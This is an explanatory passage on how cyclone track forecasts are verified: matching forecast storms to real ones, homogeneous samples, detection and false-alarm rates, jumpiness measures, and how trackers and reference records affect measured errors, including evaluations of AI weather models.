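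Storms that move into the middle latitudes lose their warm core and become extratropical, often over several days. Trackers stop following them at different points in this change, depending on whether they test for latitude, a warm core, or only pressure and rotation. In October 2017, the former Hurricane Ophelia brought destructive winds to Ireland, which lies north of 51° N. A tracker with a limit of 45° N would have dropped the storm while it was still at sea. Such a limit makes sense for a program meant only for tropical cyclones, but people in the storm's path still need a forecast after it becomes extratropical.

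Coarse grids limit how precisely a tracker can place even a well-defined storm. If the tracker uses the nearest grid point as the storm's position, the average error at the equator is about 11 km on a 0.25° grid and about 43 km on a 1° grid. This is small compared with a five-day forecast error but considerable compared with a one-day error. Trackers that interpolate between grid points largely avoid the problem.

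Long intervals between maps are harder to correct for afterwards. In 24 hours, a storm moving at 40 km/h covers 960 km, more than twice the search radius used for Pangu-Weather and farther than TempestExtremes allows between successive points. It may also have turned, merged or crossed an island. Froude and colleagues saved fields every six hours, which made it possible to follow storms within a run, whereas Bengtsson and colleagues had kept only one set a day.

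## How is a forecast storm matched to the real one across many forecast runs?

A centre that starts a run every six hours forecasts the same storm many times. Before calculating errors, a verifier has to choose how to join these forecasts into sequences that a tracker can follow storms through. The verifier then decides which forecast track corresponds to which real storm, a step known as *matching*. Both choices affect the measured error, because a forecast counts towards the average only if the tracker can follow its storm and the matching rule accepts the track.

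### Tracking along a run or at a constant lead time

The table gives the lead time, in hours, of the forecast that each run supplies for each valid time.

| Run started | Tue 00 UTC | Tue 06 UTC | Tue 12 UTC | Tue 18 UTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 00 UTC | 24 | 30 | 36 | 42 |
| Mon 06 UTC | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
| Mon 12 UTC | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
| Mon 18 UTC | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |

Each row is one run. The diagonal of 24s is a series of one-day forecasts, each from a different run.

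Bengtsson, Hodges and Froude (2005), in *Global observations and forecast skill*, tracked extratropical storms through seven series of forecasts, one for each lead time from one to seven days. This method is the closest counterpart to fixed-point verification, which also groups forecasts by lead time, and it needed much less data than saving every run at six-hour intervals.

The weakness of joining maps from successive runs is that a storm can jump from one map to the next. Suppose a storm moves east by 150 km every six hours, and three successive runs place it 100 km ahead of its true position, then 100 km behind, then 100 km ahead. In the joined series, the storm moves 50 km backwards and then 350 km forwards, though it may have moved steadily at the right speed within each run. Hodges's tracking method, which looks for smooth paths, would probably break such a track or miss it.

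The number of tracks in the northern winter of 1990–91 fell steeply with lead time. These figures are for storms tracked by sea-level pressure:

| Series | Tracks found | Real tracks matched, strict rule | Real tracks matched, loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 169 | | |
| 1-day forecasts | 167 | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| 3-day forecasts | 153 | 12.4% | 58.0% |
| 4-day forecasts | 107 | 1.2% | 34.3% |
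| 5-day forecasts | 76 | 0.0% | 20.7% |
| 7-day forecasts | 14 | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The strict rule required the two tracks to be less than 2° (222 km) apart on average and to overlap in time for 60% of their points. The loose rule required them to come within 2° of each other at least once and to overlap in time for 30% of their points.

Bengtsson and colleagues attributed the fall in the number of tracks mainly to the loss of smoothness, which affected weak storms most. They kept the tracker settings they had used for the analyses, because loosening them to accept rougher paths would have meant making a subjective choice. A storm that was present in the forecast fields but moved too erratically to be tracked therefore counted as a failed forecast, so they thought the results probably understated the model's skill. The strict rule lowered the percentages further, because a four-day forecast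 could contain the right storm and still have an average error above 222 km.

Froude and colleagues tracked along the rows instead. Their matching percentages can't be used to measure how large the earlier underestimate was, because they used a different matching rule and counted the share of forecast tracks that matched a real one, rather than the share of real tracks that matched a forecast.

### The matching rule

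A forecast track can start very close to the real one and drift hundreds of kilometres away over the following week. A limit on the average separation would reject it for being a bad forecast, even though there is no doubt which storm it represents. Froude and colleagues therefore compared positions only at the beginning. In their rule, a forecast track matches a real track if it meets two conditions:

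1. The tracks overlap sufficiently in time. If $n_A$ is the number of points in the analysed track, $n_F$ the number in the forecast track and $n_m$ the number of forecast points that coincide in time with the analysed track, then

$$100\left(\frac{2n_m}{n_A+n_F}\right)\ge T$$

2. Each of the first $k$ coinciding points of the forecast track lies less than $S$ degrees from the real storm at the same time.

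The overlap condition can reject a perfect forecast, so an unmatched track is not always a forecast failure. Suppose a real storm has 28 six-hourly points and a run starts at the 18th. A perfect forecast from that run has 11 points, all of which coincide with the real track, and the overlap is $100\times22/39=56\%$. The forecast passes if the threshold $T$ is 30% but fails if $T$ is 60%.

Froude's team tried six settings on the northern winter forecasts, which contained 16,353 eligible forecast tracks:

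| Points compared ($k$) | Largest separation ($S$) | Smallest overlap ($T$) | Forecast tracks matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2° | 60% | 29.0% |
| 4 | 4° | 60% | 41.6% |
| 4 | 4° | 30% | 58.6% |
| 1 | 2° | 60% | 38.4% |
| 1 | 4° | 60% | 46.5% |
| 1 | 4° | 30% | 65.5% |

The loosest setting accepted more than twice as many tracks as the strictest, but the average position and intensity errors at each lead time were almost the same for all six settings. Froude's team chose the second setting as a compromise. They rejected the one-point rules because they checked individual storms and found that these rules often matched the wrong tracks.

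### How reassuring the stable averages are

The stability is good evidence that the exact limit did not determine how fast the errors grew in these forecasts. The concern that matching by proximity selects the better forecasts remains, because all six settings did so. Even the loosest left out about a third of the forecast tracks, and those tracks are not counted in any of the average position errors. Froude and colleagues acknowledge that they looked only at storms that were well predicted in this sense, and advise readers to consider the percentage matched alongside the errors.

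The stable averages also do not prove that the matches were right, because the error curves barely changed even when the one-point rules produced many wrong matches.

A position limit lowers the measured mean error most when it applies late in a forecast, after the errors have grown. If forecast centres scatter around the real ones with a standard deviation of 200 km in each direction, their true mean error is 251 km. The mean error of the accepted forecasts is 226 km with a limit of 4° (445 km) and 139 km with a limit of 2°. Most of Froude's matches probably began early enough in the forecast for the errors to be well inside the limit, which would explain why changing it made so little difference.

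The limit did matter for much poorer forecasts. Froude's team also ran forecasts from analyses without satellite data, which are particularly bad in the Southern Hemisphere. Only 8.5% of those forecast tracks matched there, compared with 36.2% when the analyses used all the observations. Under the chosen rule, the gap in position error between the two sets grew with lead time, partly because the rule kept the early errors small. When the team reduced the required overlap to 30%, the poorer forecasts had position errors consistently about 2° larger. A verifier comparing a good system with a bad one should therefore repeat this kind of test for both.

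### Intensity, late storms and timing

Froude's rule has no condition on intensity. Two forecasts of the January 1991 Atlantic storm illustrate why. The run from 5 January had the wrong strength at first, but its vorticity later stayed within $1.5\times10^{-5}$ per second of the real storm's. The run from 6 January began with almost the right strength, then overestimated the peak by $3.0\times10^{-5}$ per second. Both followed the real path closely enough to clearly be forecasts of the same storm. An intensity condition applied at the start would probably have rejected the 5 January run, even though its later error was smaller, and kept the 6 January run.

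The team excluded storms that formed more than three days into a forecast because they thought a match with a real storm would then more likely be due to chance than skill. They based this on the results of Bengtsson and colleagues. These results were weak support because tracking at constant lead time had made the later forecasts look worse than they were. But when the team removed the limit to examine how early storms could be predicted, they still found very few matches more than three days before a storm appeared in the analysis.

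A forecast storm that follows the right path at the wrong speed could fail the separation test. To check for this, Froude's team compared each point on the real track with the point on the forecast track directly to its side, regardless of time. This changed the number of matches but made no noticeable difference to the average errors. Under the chosen rule, a speed error alone would rarely have prevented a match if the forecast storm started in the right place. The first and fourth points are 18 hours apart, so the storm would fall 4° behind only if it moved about 25 km/h too slowly. Timing matters more for a storm that forms during the forecast, because it may already be early or late at the first point compared.

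### Matching tropical cyclones

Matching is easier for a tropical cyclone that already exists when the forecast starts, because a warning centre has named it and reported its position. To evaluate the AI models FGN and GenCast, Alet and colleagues ran TempestExtremes on the forecasts and accepted a track if its first position was within 100 km of the real storm at lead time zero. They set no limit on the distance between the track and the real storm after that, so a forecast that met this condition still counts even if its position is very wrong by day five.

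How many storms the rule rejects depends on how accurately the analysis places them. In ECMWF's 2001 sample, the analysed centres were on average 111 km from the observed ones. If those errors scattered equally in all directions, a 100 km limit would have rejected just over half the storms at the start of the forecast. Current analyses place most storms more accurately, but weak storms with poorly defined centres are still the most likely to be rejected, so the remaining sample over-represents well-organised ones.

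A seeded tracker matches the forecast storm to the real one when it starts, so the source of its starting position matters. Alet and colleagues start the WeatherNext Cyclones tracker from best tracks (the IBTrACS collection) in historical tests, but from real-time reports (TCVitals) in live use. Historical tests therefore have an advantage over live forecasts, because analysts have corrected the best-track positions with later data.

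For a storm that forms during the run, the verifier has to search the free tracks for one close enough to the real storm in space and time, as in Froude's rule. The choice of distance and time limits then becomes important again.

A fair comparison needs the same matching rule for every system. Hu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting*, compared two parts of their ensemble, one that varied the state of the atmosphere and one that varied the parameters of the AI model. They used the same starting analyses, matching procedure and reference tracks for both, so none of these could explain a difference in the errors.

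### When two storms are close together

In August 2020, Hurricanes Laura and Marco were in the Gulf of Mexico within days of each other. In *Jumpiness in Ensemble Forecasts of Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Tracks*, Richardson, Cloke and colleagues (2024) found that ECMWF's tracker had assigned some later steps of Laura's forecasts to Marco, especially in runs that started on 24 and 25 August. The tracks began at the right storm, so checking the starting position would not have revealed the error. When Richardson's team corrected the tracks and repeated their calculations, the conclusions did not change. In a smaller sample, a few such mistakes could greatly change the average error.

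Two nearby storms can also be mismatched when the tracker makes no mistake. Suppose two real storms lie 300 km apart on an east–west line, and a forecast places both of them 180 km too far east. The western forecast storm is 180 km from its real counterpart but only 120 km from the other real storm, so a program that pairs the closest storms first will match it to the wrong one. The remaining two storms are 480 km apart and stay unmatched under a 4° limit. The verifier then records one small position error, one missed storm and one false alarm. A program that chooses the pairs with the smallest total distance will correctly report two errors of 180 km.

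Comparing several positions along each track reduces the risk of matching the wrong storm, because two storms that are close at one moment usually move apart. Matching on intensity as well might distinguish a hurricane from a weak neighbour, but it would bring back the bias that Froude's team wanted to avoid.

### Storms that appear in the forecast before they exist

A run can predict a storm that has not yet formed. To measure how often this happens, Froude and colleagues looked at runs that started when each real storm first appeared in the analyses, or earlier. In the Northern Hemisphere, runs that started at the time of first appearance predicted about 60% of the storms. Runs from one day earlier predicted about 40%, and runs from three days earlier predicted less than 10%. The percentages changed considerably with the matching rule, but even when the rule required an overlap of only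 30%, most storms had no matching forecast more than one day ahead.

"Before they exist" here means before their low-level vorticity first exceeded the tracker's threshold, although signs of the storms had probably been present higher in the atmosphere for some time.

An ensemble has many more chances to include the storm than a single forecast does. Froude, Bengtsson and Hodges, in *The Prediction of Extratropical Storm Tracks*, applied the same matching rule to every member of the ECMWF and US ensembles in 2005, and found that at least one member could give an indication of a storm seven days before it appeared in the analysis. But one matching member out of 50 is weak evidence of skill. If each member had an independent 2% chance of a coincidental match, at least one of the 50 would match 64% of the time. To show skill, more members would have to match than expected by chance, which a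 verifier could estimate by, for example, comparing the forecasts with storms from a different year.

The number of matching members also varies from one forecast to the next, so their average position can be based on very few. The ensemble study required at least five. This was much harder to meet for the US ensemble, which had only ten members besides its main forecast, and the study could not produce some of the statistics for it.

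Tropical cyclones can appear similarly early in forecasts. Cloke, Magnusson and colleagues found the first signs of genesis in ECMWF's ensemble forecasts for the Atlantic at least seven days ahead.

### Comparing successive forecasts of the same moment

Each column of the first table in this section contains forecasts of the same moment from successive runs. Reading down a column shows how the forecast changed as new observations arrived. If the storm's predicted position keeps moving back and forth, forecasters call the sequence jumpy or compare it to a windscreen wiper. Fowler, Jensen and colleagues write in *Revised forecasts, how consistent are they?* that users may lose trust in forecasts that change often or by large amounts.

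One way to measure jumpiness is to count how often successive forecasts move the predicted position across a reference track. Fowler, Brown and colleagues (2015) tried this on hurricane forecasts in *Spare change*. Its main weakness, according to Richardson's team, is that it ignores the size of the jumps. Forecasts that are 300, 50, 300 and 50 km to the right of the track never cross it, although they jump by 250 km each time, while forecasts that alternate between 10 km to the right and 10 km to the left cross it every time. The count is also coarse because, as Fowler (2011) points out in *Is Change Good?*, weather forecasts often have only a short series of updates.

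Richardson and colleagues instead measure the size of each change. They use the cross-track position, because it matters most for where a storm comes ashore. If one ensemble has $M$ members at positions $f_i$, and the next has $N$ members at positions $g_j$, the divergence between them is

$$d(f,g)=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i,j}|f_i-g_j|-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i,j}|f_i-f_j|-\frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j}|g_i-g_j|$$

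The first term is the average distance between members of different ensembles, and the other two subtract the spread within each ensemble. For two single forecasts, the divergence is the distance between them. If one ensemble has members at 0 and 200 km and the next has members at 80 and 280 km, the average position moves by 80 km but the divergence is only 40 km, because the two ensembles largely cover the same area.

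For a sequence of $L$ forecasts of the same moment, Richardson's team average the divergence over each successive pair to get the mean divergence, $\bar D$. This is large for a jumpy sequence, but also for one that moves steadily towards the right answer. To separate the two, they subtract the overall change from the first forecast to the last:

$$\text{DI}=\bar D-\frac{1}{L-1}\,d(f_{\text{first}},f_{\text{last}})$$

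Suppose six single forecasts place a storm 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 and 0 km to the right of its real track. The mean divergence is 20 km and the divergence index (DI) is zero. If the forecasts instead alternate between 10 km to the right and 10 km to the left, the mean divergence is still 20 km, but the DI is 16 km.

The study covers Atlantic storms from 2019 to 2021 in the ECMWF, Met Office and US ensembles. It includes the 139 cases with at least six successive forecasts, started 12 hours apart, from all three centres. On average, an ensemble's mean position for the same moment moved sideways by 80–90 km between the 120-hour and 108-hour forecasts, and by about 50 km between the 72-hour and 60-hour forecasts. An emergency manager deciding whether to wait for the next run can use these figures to judge how much the forecast is likely to change.

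Laura was the jumpiest case for ECMWF. Between 22 and 24 August, its successive forecasts switched between the western and central Gulf coast as the most likely place for landfall. Meanwhile, the Met Office forecasts changed little, and the US forecasts moved mostly in one direction, away from an early error to the right. Only one case in the sample had an exceptionally high divergence index at more than one centre. If difficult weather or missing observations were the main cause, the centres should have been jumpy at the same times. Richardson's team therefore suspect faults in the individual systems, or ensembles too small to represent the range of possible tracks. The US ensemble became less jumpy after a September 2020 upgrade gave it more members and a wider spread.

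Tracking failures may also have contributed to the jumps. In the ECMWF runs before 25 August, 20% to 30% of the members had no track for Laura on 27 August. If the missing members would mostly have put Laura farther west in one run and farther east in the next, the average position of the remaining members would jump even if the forecasts had barely changed.

### Whether a consistent forecast is more accurate

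Richardson's team tested whether a forecast that has stayed the same for several runs is more likely to be accurate. They correlated the change since the previous run with the error of the new forecast, at lead times from 72 to 108 hours. For comparison, they also correlated the ensemble's spread with that error.

| Ensemble | Change since last run and error | Spread and error | Mean divergence and mean error | Divergence index and mean error |
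|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.45 to 0.67 | 0.54 | −0.30 |
| Met Office | 0.22 to 0.42 | 0.38 to 0.47 | 0.56 | −0.01 |
| US | −0.01 to 0.19 | 0.27 to 0.44 | 0.67 | −0.30 |

A small change since the last run was a poor guide to accuracy, and the spread was usually a better one. The divergence index correlated negatively with error, so sequences with more back-and-forth movement had, if anything, slightly smaller errors.

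The mean divergence correlates more strongly with error, but the correlation overstates its usefulness. The last forecast in each sequence, made only 12 hours ahead, is usually close to the truth. If the earlier forecasts were far off, the forecasts must have changed a lot by then, so large errors and large total changes tend to occur together. The full sequence is also unavailable until 12 hours before the event, which is too late for most decisions.

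Successive runs can agree and still be wrong because they use the same model and similar analyses, and may repeat the same mistake. In 2025, for example, GFS runs repeatedly and wrongly predicted that Hurricane Melissa would turn out to sea. Official forecasts can be steadier than the models, partly because forecasters sometimes move the predicted track only part of the way towards new model guidance, so that they will not have to move it back if the next run disagrees.

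## What happens to the score when a forecast loses a storm or produces one that never formed?

A position error can be measured only when the forecast storm and the real storm both exist at the same valid time. An average of position errors therefore leaves out every miss, such as a hurricane that fades out of the forecast while the real one crosses the Atlantic, and every false alarm, such as a hurricane that forms only in the forecast. A model that kept only the season's easiest storm to forecast and lost all the others could have the lowest average error.

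### Which stages of a storm count

Verifiers must also choose which parts of a storm's life to score. In the National Hurricane Center's report on the 2025 season, Cangialosi and colleagues score a forecast only if the final best track classes the system as a tropical or subtropical cyclone at both the start time and the valid time. Depressions count, but tropical waves, disturbances, remnant lows and extratropical storms do not. The Center makes that classification in a review after the storm, so a forecast can drop out of the sample long after the Center issued it.

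This rule limits the statistics to one kind of storm, but it also excludes forecasts that people relied on. The Center issues forecasts for disturbances that could become tropical cyclones and affect land within 72 hours, but those that started before the cyclone formed don't count. Forecasts of the former Hurricane Ophelia's position over Ireland in 2017 would not count either, because it was extratropical by then. The rule also doesn't penalize a model that keeps a storm going for three days after the real one has dissipated.

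Including depressions also affects the average track error, because the Center's track errors are larger on average for storms that are weak when the forecast starts. The Atlantic error database for 1970–2025 on its *Forecast verification* pages excludes depressions, but the annual report includes them, so averages from the two are not directly comparable.

### Ten storms and two models

Suppose a verifier scores two-day forecasts of ten storms. The tracker finds all ten in model A's forecasts, with position errors of 110 km for the six easier storms and 335 km for the four that were hard to predict. It finds only the six easier storms in model B's forecasts, with errors of 120 km.

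| Sample | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Every storm the tracker found in that model's forecasts | 200 km (10 storms) | 120 km (6 storms) |
| Storms found in both models' forecasts | 110 km (6 storms) | 120 km (6 storms) |

On separate samples, model B looks much better, although it was slightly worse for every storm that both models predicted. This is because the four hard storms that model B lost count only against model A. The usual remedy is a *homogeneous sample*, the set of cases for which every system being compared supplies a forecast. On that sample, model A is better by 10 km. This comparison is fairer, but it gives model A no credit for predicting the four storms that model B lost.

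### How the other models change the sample

A homogeneous sample includes only cases that every model in the comparison forecast, so a model that is often missing shrinks the sample for all the others. To limit this, Cangialosi and colleagues admit a model only if it was available at least two-thirds of the time at every lead time. Google DeepMind's ensemble mean passed this test in 2025 but was not available early in the season, so the comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern North Pacific.

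Such exclusions can decide whether a forecasting centre appears to have met its target. For 2025, the National Hurricane Center's target for the average 48-hour track error in the Atlantic was 52 nautical miles (96 km). The average over all 148 cases was 53.4 nautical miles, just above the target. The homogeneous comparison with 13 models and baselines kept 135 of those cases, and the official forecasts' average error in these was 49.2 nautical miles, below it. The 13 excluded forecasts must therefore have had an average error of about 97 nautical miles, nearly twice that of the rest. Exclusions can also raise the average. At 120 hours, the homogeneous sample had five fewer cases than the full one, and the official average was 168.5 nautical miles instead of 162.0.

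Alet and colleagues compared WeatherNext Cyclones with two groups of physics-based models, regional hurricane models and global models, over the same two seasons. Both comparisons had 390 cases at day 3, but at day 4 the regional comparison had 292 and the global one had 148. That the global comparison had almost exactly half as many cases suggests that one of the global models made long forecasts from only two of its four daily runs. If so, the missing cases would reflect the forecast schedule rather than any difficulty with the storms.

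### Why few cases remain at long lead times

When Alet's team compared WeatherNext Cyclones with GenCast, the sample shrank at every step:

| Lead time (days) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,157 | 915 | 714 | 548 | 407 | 300 | 211 |

A case disappears when the real storm ends or when one of the models loses it. Storms ending probably explains most of the decline from 1,157 cases to 407 here. The number of cases for the National Hurricane Center's official Atlantic forecasts in 2025 fell by a similar proportion, about two-thirds, from 191 at 24 hours to 64 at 120 hours. For 59 of those 64 cases, all 13 models and baselines in the Center's comparison also had a forecast, so lost tracks can explain only a few of the missing cases.

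Long-lived storms account for a growing share of the surviving cases as lead time increases. If three storms last 4, 8 and 14 days and a new forecast is run every six hours, they supply 13, 29 and 53 cases at a lead time of one day, so the longest-lived storm makes up 56% of the sample. At seven days they supply 0, 5 and 29, and its share is 85%. A seven-day average therefore covers only storms that lasted at least a week after the forecast began and that no model in the comparison had lost.

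Each point on a graph of error against lead time therefore covers a partly different set of storms. If long-lived storms tend to be strong and relatively easy to track, errors will appear to grow more slowly than they really do. A verifier can check for this by recalculating the one-day error using only the forecasts that can still be scored at day seven.

The 211 cases also come from far fewer storms, and forecasts of the same storm tend to have similar errors. Alet and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole cyclones, rather than individual forecasts, when they test whether a difference between models is significant.

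Occasionally a sample grows with lead time. Another comparison by Alet's team included HAFS, a US regional hurricane model, and had 188 track cases at day 5 but 291 at day 6. HAFS forecasts end after five and a half days, and the HAFS data they used cover only the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific, so the comparison can include storms from other oceans once HAFS drops out. In their reply to referees, the team say they break the line on the graph there. Without the break, a reader might mistake the change of sample for a change in accuracy.

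### When an ensemble has a position

In an ensemble, a storm can survive in some members and vanish in others. Alet and colleagues average the storm's position over the members that still have it, and calculate an error only if at least 30% of members do, or 15 out of 50. If only 14 have it, the ensemble has no position and the case is left out of the score, as it would be for a single forecast that had lost the storm.

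The threshold can strongly affect which cases count. Suppose each of 50 members independently has a 40% chance of keeping a storm. The ensemble then supplies a position about 95% of the time if the threshold is 30% of members, but only about 10% of the time if it is 50%. A single forecast with the same 40% chance supplies a position 40% of the time. A high threshold limits the sample to storms that are likely to survive in the ensemble, while a low one includes more doubtful storms, whose average positions may rest on few members and be less stable.

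The average also leaves out the members that lost the storm. Suppose 30 members take a storm inland, where it dies, while 20 keep it at sea. Under the 30% rule, the ensemble's position is the average of the 20 at sea. If the real storm stays at sea, the ensemble may get a very small position error even though most of its members took the storm inland. Under a 50% rule, the case would not count.

Scoring the full spread of predicted positions doesn't solve this problem. Alet's team point out that their probability score for position applies only where the ensemble gives the cyclone at least a minimum chance of existing. The score rewards a realistic estimate of the uncertainty in a surviving storm's position, but it doesn't test the predicted chance that the storm survives.

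### Two objections to scoring only shared storms

In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) object to the common practice of starting the tracker at a known storm and measuring errors until either the forecast track or the real one ends, because it does not test whether a model can predict when cyclones form or die. They also say the method can't be applied to ensembles, because the storm lasts longer in some members than in others. This is too strong, since an existence threshold makes the method workable, but only by ignoring the members without a storm. They instead tracked cyclones in every forecast without using the real storms, then scored the predicted chance of a cyclone at each place.

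In the *Peer Review File* for the WeatherNext Cyclones paper, a referee raised concerns about scoring a homogeneous sample, which includes only cases in which all models predict the storm. The referee wrote that this would give a very incomplete picture, "highly favoring 'cautious' systems" that miss many storms but predict the remaining few very well, and asked for each system's hit rate as well.

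A homogeneous sample does not remove this advantage, because the system that drops the most storms largely determines which cases remain. If that system keeps a storm only when the situation is clear, the systems are compared on the cases that suit it best, and the others get no credit for good forecasts of the storms it dropped.

Alet and colleagues agreed that the paired comparison could in principle favour overly cautious systems, but gave two reasons for not adding a hit rate. First, they also scored probability forecasts for storms at every stage without pairing the models, and a system that missed many storms would do worse on that test. Second, a hit rate could be unfair to regional models such as HAFS, because forecasting centres do not always run them for every storm and a forecast that was never made would look like a miss.

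The first reason addresses the concern about the overall ranking, but the probability score combines errors in existence and position, so it does not show how many storms each model lost in the paired comparison. A verifier could easily solve the second problem by calculating the hit rate only over the runs that a centre made, and could report separately how often the model ran.

### Counting the misses and false alarms

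The *detection rate* is the simplest addition to an average position error:

$$\text{detection rate}=\frac{\text{cases with a matching forecast storm}}{\text{cases with a real storm and an available forecast run}}$$

In the example of the ten storms, model A's detection rate is 100% and model B's is 60%. Reporting these rates beside the errors helps keep readers from taking model B's 120 km as a sign that it was the better model. The detection rate doesn't account for forecast storms that never formed, so a model that predicted far too many cyclones could still score very well. A verifier therefore also needs the false alarm ratio, the share of forecast storms with no real counterpart. Some misses and false alarms come from the tracker rather than the model, so both measures reflect the performance of the model and tracker combined.

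Ahijevych, Davis and colleagues, in *Evaluating Medium-Range Tropical Cyclone Forecasts*, combined these counts in one score. They compared the GFS with MPAS-EP, a research model that has its finest grid, with a spacing of 15 km, over the eastern Pacific. Their cases came from August to early November 2014. Each matched storm was in the right category if the forecast and the real storm were both hurricanes or both weaker. The score is a version of the Heidke skill score, which measures improvement over chance. When storms are rare, it is approximately

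$$S=\frac{R+\tfrac12 W}{R+W+\tfrac12(M+F)}$$

where $R$ is the number of matched storms in the right category, $W$ the number in the wrong category, $M$ the number of misses and $F$ the number of false alarms. A storm in the right place with the wrong strength gets half credit.

Their counts for 66-hour forecasts give these results:

| | MPAS-EP | GFS |
|---|---|---|
| Matched, right category | 93 | 79 |
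| Matched, wrong category | 22 | 28 |
| Misses | 17 | 22 |
| False alarms | 63 | 31 |
| Skill at separating hurricanes from weaker storms, matched storms only | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Skill with misses and false alarms included | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The two skill scores are defined differently, so only comparisons between models on the same score are meaningful. Among matched storms, MPAS-EP was clearly better than the GFS at distinguishing hurricanes from weaker storms. When misses and false alarms are also counted, the GFS scores better, because MPAS-EP produced twice as many false alarms. The difference between 0.67 and 0.70 is small, but a score based only on matched storms would have left out the false alarms, which were MPAS-EP's main fault.

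The false alarms also helped to explain that fault. Ahijevych's team found that the 2014 MPAS forecasts had too much air crossing the equator near the surface, and too much converging air and rainfall where the false storms appeared. The average position error could not have provided this clue, because the false storms had no observed positions to compare with the forecast.

Correct negatives are harder to count, because an ocean doesn't divide naturally into separate places where no storm formed. Ahijevych and colleagues estimate the number by dividing the area away from any forecast or real storm by the area of the circle they use for matching. They enlarge that circle with lead time, reasoning that tropical cyclones depend on larger atmospheric waves, whose forecast positions become less accurate over time.

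### Scoring the formation of a storm

To score a genesis forecast, a verifier has to decide when a disturbance became a tropical cyclone, and definitions vary. The National Hurricane Center uses the first point in the best track that it classes as a tropical cyclone. Its *Forecast verification* pages show that since 2009 its best tracks have also routinely included the preceding low, so a verifier who starts from the first point of any kind may get an earlier time. Froude and colleagues used the moment when a storm's rotation first exceeded a threshold, which could give yet another time.

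The verifier must then choose how close in time and space a forecast has to be. Suppose a model forms a cyclone 18 hours early and 300 km from where the real one forms. This is a hit if the limits are 24 hours and 500 km, but if they are 12 hours and 200 km, it counts as both a miss and a false alarm, which is the double penalty again. Wider limits avoid that but allow more coincidental matches, especially in a busy season. Repeating the calculation with several limits shows how much the result depends on the choice.

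The same referee noted that genesis has no agreed definition and asked Alet's team to evaluate it directly. They declined, partly because the recorded time and place of genesis are so uncertain, and partly because their probability scores already cover storms that form during the forecast. Without testing it, they said they expected their model to do much better than ECMWF's ensemble, which they called "overly sensitive", because they had trained their model to reproduce the genesis criteria in the historical record. Even a good result would partly reflect how well the model had learned the record's definition of genesis, rather than a better forecast of the weather.

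The National Hurricane Center largely avoids the problem of exact timing in its outlooks. Its forecasters mark areas of disturbed weather and give the chance, in steps of 10%, that a cyclone will form within 48 hours and within seven days. The verifier checks whether cyclones formed from about 20% of the disturbances given a 20% chance. A single disturbance in that group that never develops is not a false alarm, because four out of five should not develop.

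Cangialosi and colleagues evaluated 664 Atlantic genesis forecasts in 2025. The 48-hour probabilities were generally accurate, though slightly too low between 70% and 90%. The seven-day probabilities were too low between 10% and 30%. The marked areas contained the place of genesis 81% of the time, and those with a high probability did so 99% of the time. These location figures are hard to judge without knowing the size of the areas, because an area covering the whole ocean would always contain the place of genesis. The forecasts also come out every six hours and often concern the same disturbance, so they provide much less evidence than 664 separate disturbances would.

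A tracker's minimum-lifetime rule also makes genesis and decay harder to score. Price and colleagues add ten days of past analyses to the start of each forecast so that the rule does not remove storms already near their end. The rule can also remove storms that form late in the run, so they report results only to day 9 of their 15-day forecasts.

### Charging for a missing track

Instead of reporting detection separately, a verifier can assign an error to each lost storm. In the example of the ten storms, let the penalty be $P$ km for each of the four storms that model B lost. Its average becomes

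$$\frac{6\times120+4P}{10}=72+0.4P$$

which equals model A's 200 km when $P$ is 320 km. With a smaller penalty model B wins, and with a larger one model A wins. The person who sets the penalty can therefore decide the result.

One defensible penalty is the error of the CLIPER baseline, which a forecaster could still use when the model loses a storm. In the 2025 Atlantic season, CLIPER's average error at 48 hours was 353 km. With that penalty, model B's average error would be 213 km, and model A would score better. Using CLIPER's error for each lost storm would be better still, because those storms may be harder or easier to forecast than average.

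A penalty for false alarms has no such natural value, because there is no real storm to measure a distance from. It has to be based on the cost of responding to the forecast, which differs between users.

### When removing a bad forecast is fair

Verifiers sometimes remove forecasts that have gone wildly wrong. DeMaria and colleagues (2024) removed three runaway forecasts when they evaluated AI weather models' predictions of tropical cyclone track and intensity. A few such cases can greatly increase the average error. If 300 forecasts include three with position errors of 3,000 km and the rest average 250 km, the overall average is 278 km. If the same three are among only 30 forecasts, as might happen at a long lead time, the average is 525 km.

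Whether it is fair to remove a forecast with a large error depends on where the error arose. If the tracker jumped to another low while the model still had the storm in a sensible place, the error doesn't reflect the quality of the forecast. The best response is to correct the track, as Richardson's team did for Hurricane Laura, because deleting it would also discard a valid forecast. If the model's own fields show the storm far off course, a forecaster using the model would have seen it there too, and removing the forecast makes the model look more reliable than it is. A run that failed because of a corrupted input file should be counted as a missing forecast.

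The verifier should also set the rule for removing cases before seeing the scores, apply it to every model, and publish the averages with and without the removed cases. Reporting the median as well makes removal less necessary, because three extreme errors among 300 hardly change the median, however large they are.

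## How much do the tracking program and the reference record change the measured error?

The error along a storm's track is the difference between an estimate that a tracker takes from the forecast fields and one from a best track or an analysis. Changing the tracker or the reference can therefore change the error even when the forecast stays the same. The effect on position error is usually small after the first day or two, but the effect on intensity error can exceed the difference between a good model and a poor one.

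### Four trackers on the same analyses

Bourdin and colleagues ran their four trackers on six-hourly ERA5 fields from 1980 to 2019. UZ (TempestExtremes with its common settings) and CNRM (a French program) identify storms by low pressure and a warm core. OWZ and TRACK identify them mainly by rotation. For the reference, the study used about 3,500 storms that had reached tropical-storm strength and lasted at least a day, taken from IBTrACS, the worldwide collection of best tracks. A detected track matched a real storm if any of its points lay within 300 km of the storm at the same time.

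At first the trackers found 75% to 85% of the real storms, but between 18% and 60% of their tracks were false alarms. Many of these were strong extratropical lows. Bourdin's team therefore removed tracks with no more than one point on the tropical side of the subtropical jet, a band of strong winds high in the atmosphere. CNRM's false alarm ratio fell from 60% to 15%, and no tracker's share of real storms found fell by more than about one percentage point. These are the results after filtering:

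| | UZ | CNRM | OWZ | TRACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real storms found | 74% | 74% | 76% | 84% |
| False alarm ratio | 9% | 15% | 25% | 36% |
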